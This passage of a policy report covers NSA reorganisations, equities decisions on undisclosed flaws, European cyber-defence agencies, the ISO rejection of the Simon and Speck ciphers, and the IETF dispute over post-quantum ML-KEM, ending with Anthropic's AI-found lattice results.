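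That protection matters because the clearinghouse collects flaws that have no patch yet. Moussouris warned in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that a thief could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The Shadow Brokers' leak showed that even the NSA could lose such a collection. Moussouris also saw value in a clearinghouse that removes duplicate reports and sends each fix to everyone who needs it, provided it has enough analysts.

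Whether a flaw found with AI goes through the equities process depends on who finds it. The charter covers any zero-day that the government discovers, whatever the method, so a flaw that the NSA found with an AI model should qualify. The NSA may already be finding flaws this way, since CPO Magazine mentions reports that it has used Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses. No public document confirms that the agency submits those flaws to the equities process.

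Flaws that companies find are mostly outside the equities process. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the manufacturer is aware of it, and most people who find one will tell the manufacturer first. The process then places no limit on what an intelligence agency does with the information before a patch comes out. The charter would not prohibit an NSA analyst who saw such a report in the clearinghouse from passing it to the agency's hackers. Nothing public indicates that this has happened, or even that NSA staff can see the incoming reports.

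The government has closed a similar gap before. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian departments to accept reports from outside researchers about flaws in the departments' websites and systems. The directive barred the departments from submitting those reports to the equities process, so that researchers would not fear they were supplying flaws to spies. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the announcement of Gold Eagle mentions the equities process or makes a comparable promise to the companies that are now handing over their unpatched flaws.

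## The 2016 merger of the defensive directorate into operations

Before the NSA argues for keeping or disclosing a flaw, its staff have to agree on a position, which depends partly on how much influence the defensive staff have. Until 2016 they had their own division, the Information Assurance Directorate, whose head reported to the NSA's director. President Obama's Review Group wanted to make it a separate agency, but the NSA merged it with the spying side instead. The NSA created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019 and began reorganising again in 2026.

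### The proposal to move defence out of the NSA

Clarke and colleagues proposed changes to the NSA's structure in Recommendations 22 to 25 of their 2013 report. They doubted that anyone designing an agency from scratch would give it so many jobs, and wrote that the NSA "is and should be a foreign intelligence organization". The government adopted very little of what they proposed.

| Recommendation | Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
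|---|---|---|
| 22 | The Senate confirms the NSA's director, and civilians can hold the post | Congress required Senate confirmation in 2014, but the director is still a general |
| 23 | The NSA gives up most work other than foreign intelligence | Not adopted |
| 24 | Different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force | Not adopted |
| 25 | The Information Assurance Directorate becomes a separate agency | Not adopted, and the directorate no longer exists |

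Under Recommendation 25, the new Defense Information Assurance Agency would have stayed in the Defense Department but reported to the Secretary's cyber policy office instead of intelligence officials. Clarke and his colleagues would have preferred to make it the core of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber defences, but they expected Congress to resist moving its budget out of the Defense Department.

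The group's reasons were the conflict of interest between offence and defence, the low visibility of defensive work to senior managers, and the need to regain the trust of companies and academics. The directorate's original job, protecting military communications, was also a shrinking part of American cybersecurity. The directorate increasingly helped secure other government networks and private systems, which the group did not consider suitable work for a spy agency.

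Clarke and his colleagues conceded that attackers and defenders would still have to share technical knowledge, but did not explain how a separate defensive agency would get the NSA to share its most valuable secrets. The director of a single agency can order the codebreakers to tell the defenders what they know, whereas a separate agency could only ask, and codebreakers who feared losing a source would have a reason to refuse.

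The White House rejected part of the President's Review Group's plan before the group officially delivered it. Newspapers reported on a draft in December 2013, and the next day a spokesperson announced that one officer would continue to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* describes this as an attempt to pre-empt the group's findings.

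### What the NSA did instead

Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, presented a reorganisation called NSA21 to his staff on 4 February 2016. According to the NSA (2016), six new directorates would replace the old structure, but the agency's two missions would not change.

The new Operations Directorate took over the operational parts of both the Information Assurance Directorate and the much larger Signals Intelligence Directorate. A new Capabilities Directorate absorbed the rest of the defensive work and the old Technology Directorate. Neal Ziring, who had been the defensive side's technical director, took the same role there. An Engagement and Policy Directorate took charge of the agency's dealings with outsiders, so that the NSA would "speak with one voice". The Information Assurance Directorate had managed many of its own relationships with companies.

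The changes began to take effect at the end of August 2016, and the new structure was fully working by December 2017. The directorate's last head, Curtis Dukes, told reporters that "the mission will continue". In CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, Dukes says his staff had helped respond to every major cyber incident of the previous two years, including the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. They had also worked with Microsoft for almost two years, from 2012 to 2014, on the problem of "pass the hash" attacks, in which an intruder copies the scrambled form of a password from one Windows computer and uses it to log in to others without learning the password.

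The defensive directorate was joining a much larger organisation with a different job, but published estimates disagree on how much larger. The Washington Post, in a report that emptywheel quotes, gave the defensive directorate about 3,000 people and the signals intelligence side about eight times as many. The historian Matthew Aid told CyberScoop that signals intelligence was only about twice as large. Defenders would have made up about a ninth of the combined workforce on the first estimate and a third on the second. It isn't clear from either account whether the totals include military personnel and contractors, which could change the ratio a great deal.

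The agency had surveyed 4,500 employees, held 120 focus groups and interviewed 100 people from inside and outside the NSA, but it told the public little about the plan. Aid said it had kept the details "extremely closely held", whereas the previous big reorganisation, under General Michael Hayden, had involved months of preparation and extensive briefings for Congress. Leaders of both intelligence committees cautiously supported the plan.

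### Whether the merger would help the defenders

Rogers publicly defended the merger mainly as a way to make the agency more efficient. He told the workforce that the new structure would let it combine its talents and make the most of its resources. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, told CyberScoop that enemy and friendly networks were no longer separate and that "there's only one global network", so each mission should use what the other learns. For example, analysts who have broken into a foreign hacking group's computers may see which American companies it plans to attack and which tools it will use. Defenders can use that information only if they get it quickly.

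Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also said that the line between collecting intelligence and protecting American information had become "virtually nonexistent" in cyberspace, because a flaw that needs fixing at home is often an opportunity to spy abroad. This gives attackers and defenders a good reason to tell each other about flaws. But it also creates a conflict over whether to fix a flaw or use it, and putting both groups under one manager does not resolve that conflict.

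Inglis accepted that a small organisation could be overwhelmed in a merger and called the critics' concerns fair. He thought the new structure contained a remedy, because it made the head of operations responsible for defence as well as spying. "The strong bias has to be to defense as job one," he said. That would have been an improvement if the agency had judged its managers by how well they protected American networks. But successful defence is hard to see, as the Review Group had pointed out, and the merger did not make it easier for senior officials to see. A manager with both missions could still expect more credit for finding a new source of intelligence than for preventing an attack.

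Critics were more concerned about how the change would look. Farrell thought the merger made more rational use of the agency's resources but expected it to damage the NSA's credibility. The cybersecurity scholar Susan Landau had written about the risks of surveillance technology in her 2011 book *Surveillance or Security*, which Clarke and his colleagues cited when discussing the NSA's conflict of interest. Dual_EC_DRBG had given cryptographers a particular reason to worry about who advised NIST.

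Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* argued that if the NSA's codemakers now belonged to an organisation that spent most of its effort on breaking codes, the law should no longer require NIST to consult them on encryption standards. NIST could still ask for their advice. The article also urged Congress to create an independent body that would look for weaknesses in existing ciphers, design better ones and test federal networks by attacking them. This body would work openly and for everyone's security, including that of people abroad. The proposal went further than the Review Group's, which would have kept the new agency within the Defense Department.

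Removing the duty to consult the NSA would have made it easier for NIST to ignore bad advice, but NIST also needed its own cryptographers to recognise bad advice. It had accepted Dual_EC_DRBG partly because its staff could not evaluate the algorithm without the NSA's help. An independent body with enough experts would have dealt with this problem.

Richard "Dickie" George, the directorate's former technical director, thought both sides were exaggerating how much would change. He told CyberScoop that in offence and defence "it's the same people, the same techniques and they've always talked". He expected the main difficulty to be perception, which he had dealt with throughout his career. Aid, citing friends at the agency, described the two directorates as "almost like two different tribes", but he meant their cultures, and George did not deny that these differed.

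If George was right, the merger's supporters were promising cooperation that the agency already had. But his account also weakens the critics' case, because it implies that the old directorate had never kept much distance from the codebreakers. The directorate's record supports his account. Having a separate directorate didn't stop the NSA from getting Dual_EC_DRBG into a federal standard in 2006, when George was the directorate's technical director. It also didn't stop the NSA from hiding the flaw behind EternalBlue from Microsoft while Dukes's staff were helping the company with "pass the hash".

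Aid expected the defenders to attend the same meetings and do the same work after the merger as before, "but it's being demoted". The most important change was probably the loss of a senior official whose only job was defence and who reported directly to the agency's director. That official might lose an argument about a flaw, but could at least make sure that the director heard it.

### The Cybersecurity Directorate of 2019

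Rogers's successor, General Paul Nakasone, partly reversed the merger within three years. On 23 July 2019 he announced a new Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, who had helped lead the NSA's work against Russian election interference. She would report directly to him. CyberScoop's *‘This isn’t IAD 2.0’* reports that Nakasone thought the agency had lost its focus on cybersecurity after earlier reorganisations.

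Since he was responsible for the agency, this is better evidence against the merger than its critics' predictions in 2016. But he did not accuse the spying side of suppressing the defenders. Defence can lose focus simply because its staff are spread across several directorates and nobody is responsible for it full-time.

The NSA (2019) explained that it wanted to "reinvigorate our white hat mission", work more closely with other departments and give more information to the people who needed it. (White hat hackers look for weaknesses in order to fix them.) Neuberger said the directorate would concentrate on putting intelligence to practical use. For example, the Department of Homeland Security was helping the NSA identify the banking systems most vulnerable to hacking, such as those that carry very large payments between banks. The NSA's analysts could then watch for signs that foreign hackers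 were interested in those systems.

Officials disagreed about how new the Cybersecurity Directorate was. In Breaking Defense's *NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate Is 'Back to the Future'* (2019), a former Defense Department official calls it more a restoration of the old model than a transformation. An intelligence official recalls that many people had criticised the 2016 merger because the Information Assurance Directorate (IAD) had been the agency's main link to industry, especially in Silicon Valley. An NSA spokesperson says, "This isn't IAD 2.0."

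Both descriptions are partly right. The new directorate gave defence its own head again, with direct access to the NSA's director, and made someone responsible again for working with companies. But the agency said the directorate would "unify" its foreign intelligence and cyberdefence missions (CNN, 2019). It drew its staff from several parts of the agency, and the spokesperson said these might include the unit that hacks foreign computers. The Operations Directorate continued alongside it. The defenders still had the same boss as the spies, although the Review Group had wanted them to have a different one.

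Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the directorate's goal but was surprised to see another major reorganisation so soon. According to NWAOnline, military contractors were open to the idea but were waiting to see what it achieved.

The agency did become more open about flaws, but the change began before the new directorate. In June 2019, before Nakasone announced the directorate, the NSA publicly urged Windows users to install a patch for a serious flaw known as BlueKeep. In January 2020, three months after the directorate started work, the agency let Microsoft credit it with finding the Windows certificate flaw. The damage from EternalBlue may have done more than the reorganisation to change the agency's habits.

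### Departures and another reorganisation

President Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, and his deputy, Wendy Noble, in April 2025. Soon afterwards, officials pulled Dave Luber, the head of the Cybersecurity Directorate, from the RSAC Conference, a major security industry meeting in San Francisco. Luber retired at the end of May after 38 years at the agency. He had apparently been considering retirement for some time, so the firings may not have been the cause (Nextgov/FCW, *NSA cyber chief to retire at end of month, people familiar say*, 2025). The agency was also trying to cut its civilian staff by 8 percent (HSToday, *Dave Luber Set to Retire as NSA Director of Cybersecurity*).

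The directorate then went about a year without a permanent head. David Imbordino became its acting chief early in 2026, and Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) reports that the agency chose him for the permanent post that June. Holly Baroody became his deputy, and Bruce Jones took over the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with companies. Such vacancies make it harder to build trust outside the agency, because companies often rely on officials they know personally. No public evidence indicates that the vacancies changed how the NSA decided whether to disclose flaws.

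In September 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command since March, told staff about a much larger change. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence will replace the existing directorates. Rudd gave the agency 30 days to start carrying out the plan, and a former official expected the centres to be fully working by January 2027.

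Matishak's sources say the aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. Cybersecurity keeps its own chief, but the change is meant to serve the agency's military customers, not to protect the defenders' independence. The main hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, is expected to join the global intelligence centre. That would keep the hackers and the defenders under different chiefs, although both would still answer to Rudd. In September it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

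Current and former officials told Matishak that they considered NSA21 a failure that had created more bureaucratic confusion. Their complaint differs from the one outsiders made in 2016, because a confused organisation can serve both missions badly without either taking priority over the other. The officials spoke anonymously and may have had their own reasons for disliking Rogers's plan, but Nakasone's earlier judgment is consistent with theirs.

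Nakasone, by then a member of OpenAI's board, called the new overhaul "probably necessary" in October 2026 but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. He pointed to the speed of modern attacks (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). In 2018 intruders took hours to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes. This speed strengthens the case for keeping intelligence and defence close together, because a warning that has to pass between two agencies may arrive too late. It matters much less for decisions about undisclosed flaws, which officials have days or weeks to make.

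Nakasone also warned that the government's national security workforce was ageing, with half of it over 50 and 13.5 percent already able to retire. Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) reports that the NSA had started recruiting again by November, about eighteen months after it set out to shrink.

### Britain, Germany and France

Britain, like the United States, keeps its main cyber defenders inside its signals intelligence agency, while Germany and France have moved theirs out.

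| Country | Main defensive body | Where it sits | Who gathers signals intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The NSA's cybersecurity arm, for National Security Systems | Inside the NSA | The NSA |
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Inside GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Under the interior ministry | The foreign intelligence service (BND), under the Chancellery |
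| France | National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | Under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat | Mainly the foreign intelligence service (DGSE), under the armed forces ministry |

The American entry is incomplete because it leaves out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of the Department of Homeland Security that has defended civilian networks since 2018. The agency has its own technical staff, but most of the government's cryptographers still work for the NSA.

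Britain opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016, a few weeks after the NSA began dissolving its defensive directorate. The centre absorbed GCHQ's information security arm and several smaller government bodies. It is part of GCHQ but has its own chief executive and an office in London, away from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. Companies and the press can deal with it without going through GCHQ's intelligence staff. Britain made its defensive staff more visible while the United States made its own less visible, but both countries kept them inside their spy agencies.

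The centre also has some power over how GCHQ handles flaws. When GCHQ published its equities process in 2018, it said its starting position was to disclose them. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, whereas in the United States the NSA as a whole provides the secretariat. The British arrangement gives the defenders a formal advantage, but GCHQ publishes too little about individual decisions for outsiders to tell how often they use it.

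In one public case, the NCSC, a defensive body inside the British spy agency GCHQ, reported a Windows flaw called BlueKeep to Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch in May 2019 and credited the NCSC. A malicious program could have used BlueKeep to spread by itself, as WannaCry had used EternalBlue. The flaw affected only older versions of Windows, and GCHQ has not said how long it had known about it. Even so, the NCSC gave up a flaw that GCHQ's hackers would have found very useful.

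Germany's BSI grew out of the central cipher office of the BND, an intelligence service. The office made and broke codes. The government turned part of it into a civilian security office, and the BSI opened under the interior ministry in January 1991. Its first president, Otto Leiberich, had run the cipher office. The BND continued to gather signals intelligence.

This came close to what the Review Group later recommended for the United States, but the BSI's new parent ministry, the interior ministry, had conflicting interests too. It also supervises the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, both of which want to get into suspects' computers. The BSI's founding law required it to give such agencies technical support. In 2015 the German news site Netzpolitik published internal documents showing that the BSI had worked on police spyware with the Federal Criminal Police Office,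 although it had publicly denied cooperating. The coalition government that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent.

France created its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in 2009 from an earlier information security office. It answers to neither the intelligence services nor the police, because it reports to the prime minister through the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy across departments. ANSSI protects government networks and important companies, and leaves offensive operations to the armed forces and intelligence services. It still shares information with them, and they meet regularly to coordinate the response to serious attacks.

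### Evidence that separation changes trust or conduct

The French government's 2018 strategic review of cyberdefence contrasted the French model, which separates defence from attack, with the British and American one. It argued that companies accept help from the state more readily when the people offering it don't also conduct attacks. This is plausible, since a company that lets government engineers into its network exposes its weaknesses to them. But the review was defending the government's own arrangement, and it did not measure trust under any other. There also appears to be no study comparing how companies in these four countries behave.

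The dispute over police access to encrypted messages offers some evidence of how defensive agencies behave. In 2016, while the French interior minister was calling for action against encrypted messaging, ANSSI's director, Guillaume Poupard, told other officials in a letter, which later leaked, that he opposed any general weakening of encryption. Two years later, the NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, and GCHQ's technical director for codebreaking, Crispin Robinson, proposed that messaging companies should be able to add a police officer to a conversation without telling the other participants. In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts signed an open letter against the idea.

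The Review Group would have predicted roughly this difference between Poupard and Levy, since Poupard had no codebreaking colleagues to consider and Levy was writing with one. But the two men were responding to different proposals, and Levy and Robinson had argued openly for a method that they believed left the encryption itself intact. A separate defensive agency might also have supported that method. The BSI's work on police spyware shows that an agency separate from a foreign intelligence service can still face pressure to help with surveillance.

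Technical standards allow a closer comparison. The equation of an elliptic curve contains fixed numbers, and a designer who secretly knew how to break certain curves could choose numbers that produce one of them. In 2005 a German working group that included the BSI published a set of curves called Brainpool and explained how it had derived the numbers from the digits of pi and e, so anyone could repeat the calculation. Some suspicion remained, because a dishonest designer could have tried many reasonable-looking recipes until one gave a weak curve, as Bernstein, Lange and several colleagues later demonstrated. But Brainpool's method left far less room for manipulation than the secret choice of P and Q in Dual_EC_DRBG.

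France's ANSSI published a curve in 2011 without explaining where the numbers came from. Nobody has found a weakness in it, and the agency may have chosen it carefully, but its users have to trust that it did. France had separated its defenders from its spies more completely than Germany had, yet the German curves were easier to check. The NSA could also publish how it derives its numbers without changing its structure.

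## Speck and post-quantum encryption: standards work after Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2014, the NSA asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices. Delegates from other countries asked how the agency had chosen the ciphers' settings, but got few answers. ISO dropped the proposal in 2018, although nobody had broken either cipher. Distrust of the NSA has since complicated the more important decision of how to use new encryption that should withstand quantum computers. NIST, which had published the NSA's backdoored algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG, recovered its reputation much faster than the NSA did.

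### How NIST recovered

In February 2014 NIST published draft rules for developing encryption standards and asked for comments. That spring it invited outside cryptographers and security experts to review its work. Kostyuk and Landau report that Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, advised NIST to rely much less on the NSA and to put everything the two agencies told each other about standards in writing and on the public record. The reviewers accepted that NIST should keep consulting the NSA, but they wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice.

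Under rules finalized in 2016, NIST accepts contributions to a proposed standard only in writing, which leaves a record of who suggested each change. If the NSA helps to develop a standard, NIST names the agency as the designer, though the law may prevent NIST from naming individual staff. If that rule had been in force ten years earlier, users of Dual_EC_DRBG would have known that the NSA designed it.

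NIST also hired more cryptographers. It had four when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. Five or six visiting researchers join them each year, some paid by foreign governments.

For its most important standards, NIST relies on open contests like the one that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its call for post-quantum encryption, meaning methods that should resist quantum computers, attracted 82 entries from 25 countries. Contests make it harder to slip in a backdoor, because entrants have a strong incentive to look for faults in each other's designs. But the NSA can still privately advise NIST on which entry to choose, and the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had helped document the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor, doubted that such conversations had stopped.

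Kostyuk and Landau consider Bernstein an outlier. Most cryptographers kept working with NIST, partly because of the reforms and partly because of goodwill from the AES contest. One member of a federal advisory board saw the backdoor as something that had "happened" to NIST. There was also nobody to replace it. Few foreigners would trust a Chinese or Russian standard. European governments tend to treat encryption as a matter of national security, which lies outside the European Union's powers, and companies would be suspected of favouring their own products. The strong turnout for NIST's contests is therefore only partly a sign of trust. Winning designs are used all over the world, which gives even cryptographers who doubt NIST a good reason to enter.

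The NSA's reputation did not recover in the same way, and people began to suspect its older work too. In the 1990s the agency generated fifteen elliptic curves, which NIST later recommended. The curves drew no complaints for sixteen years, and nobody has found a weakness in them since, but after the Snowden reports several standards groups considered replacing them.

### Two ciphers for small devices

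The NSA published the ciphers Simon and Speck in June 2013, the month newspapers began reporting on Snowden's documents. Both encrypt data on devices with very little computing power, such as sensors and the radio tags that track goods. They use only a few simple operations, with Simon designed for hardware and Speck for software. Unlike Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, they were completely public from the start.

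The NSA's Research Directorate designed the Simon and Speck ciphers. The agency's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* advised anyone whose device could run AES with a 256-bit key to use that instead. Curtis Dukes, the last head of the Information Assurance Directorate, told Reuters that his staff had not developed the ciphers and that there were "legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed them (iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, 2017).

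The NSA did not at first publish a design rationale, the document in which designers normally list the attacks they tried and explain their choices. Kondo, Sasaki and Iwata (2016), in *On the Design Rationale of SIMON Block Cipher*, noted that the NSA had also given no detailed security analysis. The most important choice was the number of rounds. Each extra round makes a cipher slower but harder to break, so designers look for the fewest rounds that leave a comfortable security margin. An agency that knew a secret attack could choose slightly too few rounds to stop it, and the cipher would still look secure to everyone else.

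The United States proposed the ciphers to ISO in October 2014. ISO had adopted a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG nine years earlier, and many delegates remembered it. ISO made two of the NSA's designers editors of the project, which put them in charge of answering objections to their own work. When experts asked for a design rationale at a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the editors replied that providing it was not the designers' job.

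After that meeting, a German delegate wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven of his country's experts were "very concerned". Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." Others objected on the technical grounds that the ciphers had no established users and that academics had broken weakened versions. Chris Mitchell of the British delegation supported the proposal because nobody had broken the full ciphers, but said that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent".

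The proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the countries that voted for or against it.

| National vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Summer 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

After the first vote, the NSA withdrew all but the largest versions of the ciphers and published a 22-page explanation, *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017). These steps won the second vote, but the explanation did not settle the main question.

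The designers wrote that every version had a safety margin of more than 25 percent, meaning that the best attack would leave more than a quarter of the rounds unbroken. Other experts tried to reproduce that margin from the designers' figures. The largest version of Simon has 72 rounds. According to the designers, the best single pattern an attacker could exploit fades after 37 rounds, and combining many patterns might extend its reach by 50 percent, to about 55. An attacker can usually add a round at each end, for a total of 57. That leaves 15 rounds, a margin of 21 percent.

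The designers replied that 50 percent had been a deliberate overestimate and changed it to 25 percent. The same calculation then gives a margin of about a third. They cited published research and an internal analysis that they did not release, so the other delegates could not tell which figure to believe.

Delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. An honest agency might also refuse, because even a "no" would reveal something about its abilities to foreign codebreakers. IBM had kept the design rules of the Data Encryption Standard secret for nineteen years for a similar reason, but after Dual_EC_DRBG few delegates were willing to wait that long for answers.

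When the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The group said its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security, but that there was not enough confidence in them. Two of the leading opponents called their talk about the vote *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018). Much of what is public about the closed meetings comes from opponents, so this account may omit some of the NSA's better arguments. Later that year, a different ISO group adopted both ciphers for radio tags.

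Outside research has so far supported the NSA. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that Simon and Speck had backdoors, although he had been one of the first to warn against Dual_EC_DRBG. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) lists the best known attacks on the smallest versions as of July 2026. These reach 23 of Simon's 32 rounds and 14 of Speck's 22, which leaves margins of 28 and 36 percent. Even on these shortened ciphers, the attacks are only about four and eleven times faster, respectively, than trying every key. The results suggest that the designers' claim of a 25 percent margin was reasonable. They do not settle the argument about the largest versions, because the smallest were never part of the ISO proposal.

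ISO therefore probably turned down two sound ciphers. The decision did the rest of the world little harm, because AES and other small ciphers were available. Delegates who could not see the NSA's analysis had to weigh a small benefit against the risk of approving a second backdoor, so rejecting the proposal made sense. The decision hurt the NSA more, because it had wanted an ISO standard so that its commercial suppliers would adopt the ciphers.

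### Whether to keep the old encryption as a hedge

Most computers have used elliptic curves to agree on the secret key for a connection, but a large quantum computer could break that method. Spies can record traffic now and decrypt it once they have such a computer, so a replacement has to be in place well before one is built. In 2024 NIST published a replacement, ML-KEM, which came out of its open contest.

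ML-KEM is much younger than elliptic curves, and new methods sometimes fail. SIKE, another entry in NIST's contest, survived until the fourth round before researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer. Many engineers therefore use ML-KEM together with an elliptic curve. The combined exchange, or hybrid, has two steps:

1. The computers carry out both exchanges side by side, which gives them two shared secrets.
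2. They join the two secrets and scramble the result with a standard function to make a single key.

An attacker needs both secrets to calculate the key, so the elliptic curve still protects the traffic if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, and ML-KEM protects it if someone builds a quantum computer. In the most common combination, the elliptic curve adds only 32 bytes to the thousand or so that each side sends for ML-KEM.

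The NSA lets National Security Systems use ML-KEM alone. In its guidance for CNSA 2.0, its current set of approved algorithms, the agency says it has confidence in ML-KEM and sees no security need for a second method. It also warns that hybrids make software more complicated and will force everyone to make another change later to remove the elliptic curves. This is a fair engineering argument, since complicated software tends to have more mistakes.

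The dispute has centred on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer organisation that writes the internet's technical standards. The IETF working group that maintains TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has been considering a document that would standardise the use of ML-KEM on its own in TLS. A separate document covers the hybrid.

Bernstein is the best-known opponent. He argued on his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), that the NSA could use its money to corrupt how groups like the IETF agree on standards. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) quotes him accusing the agency of using stronger encryption for its own important data while building a market for weaker products, as it had with Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA does require two layers of encryption when its customers protect classified data with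 commercial products. But both layers can use the same method, so the rule mainly guards against faulty products and does little to protect against a flaw in the mathematics.

He also has a personal stake, because he designed the elliptic curve in the most common hybrid and worked on rivals to ML-KEM in NIST's contest. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but the case for a second layer of encryption that adds little overhead doesn't depend on who makes it.

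The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought the accusation made no sense. In a discussion of *NSA and IETF, Part 2*, Valsorda (2025) pointed out that the NSA requires ML-KEM for its own top-secret information, and that the mathematics rules out a backdoor that only the agency could use. ML-KEM has no equivalent of the fixed points in Dual_EC_DRBG, because each user's software generates new public numbers for every key. The researchers who designed it, most of them European, also worked in public.

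Valsorda's argument is convincing about a planted backdoor. It is weaker against the possibility that the NSA has found a flaw in ML-KEM that everyone else has missed, as it apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. Even then, the agency would be exposing its own secrets to anyone else who found the flaw. It took a similar risk when it left the flaw behind EternalBlue in place, but it did not order the whole government to adopt that flaw, as it would be doing with ML-KEM.

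A more practical disagreement is whether the document matters. Salz (2025), an engineer at the internet company Akamai, replied in *NSA up to their old tricks* that ML-KEM alone had "zero uptake" in TLS, while the hybrid was already common on the web. Williams (2025) answered in the same discussion that current use was irrelevant, because companies that want government contracts have to follow the NSA's list. Government purchasing had helped spread Dual_EC_DRBG in the same way.

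For now Salz is right about the web. Chrome, Edge and recent versions of Firefox offer the hybrid, and it protects up to two-thirds of the human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company (Antipov 2026, *ML-KEM*).

Governments disagree as well. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* records that the Netherlands recommends hybrids for TLS. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI also recommend them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is closer to the NSA and treats hybrids as a temporary measure. The two defensive agencies that sit inside spy agencies are therefore more willing to drop the old method. Four or five countries are too few to rule out coincidence, and the British and American agencies have reasonable engineering grounds for their positions.

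The IETF has struggled to reach a decision. Its working groups look for rough consensus instead of counting votes, and they issue a "last call" for objections before approving a document. The TLS group issued one in November 2025 and another in February 2026. Bernstein complained on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that opponents had to spell out their objections again each time, while some supporters just posted "+1". He also accused the IETF's managers of censoring one of his objections (cr.yp.to, *NSA and IETF, part 4*, 2025).

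Lee (2026) reported in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that by July 2026 the group was holding a last call on the eighth revision. A participant in the same discussion thought that both sides were bringing in supporters, and that the revision had addressed some objections but not the fundamental one. Bernstein was still writing about the dispute in mid-August, in *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) on the cr.yp.to blog. No final decision appears to have followed by early December.

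### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published new mathematical results about lattices, the basis of ML-KEM. Its unreleased Claude models had found them, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) explains that such a grid is easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's related standard for digital signatures, use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes them more efficient but may also help an attacker.

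Anthropic's main result is an attack on structured lattices that exploits this pattern and needs a quantum computer. The company had shared its findings two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not currently threaten the two standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of practical reach.

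Under the new attack, the work of breaking a structured lattice rises much more slowly with the size of its repeating blocks than the roughly exponential rate cryptographers had expected. As a simplified illustration, doubling the block size from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² operations at an exponential rate, but only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ at a rate like the new attack's. These figures leave out the enormous extra computation the real attack requires. ML-KEM always uses blocks of 256 and becomes stronger by adding more of them, so the improvement does not carry over directly. CIRG still expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will extend to the standards.

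The usual hybrid would not stop this attack, because a quantum computer large enough to run it could also break the elliptic curve. The attack therefore supports Bernstein's case for hybrids less than it first appears to. The curve would help against attacks that run on ordinary computers. Anthropic found no improvement in these attacks, although CIRG mentions separate recent work that slightly speeds them up on structured lattices.

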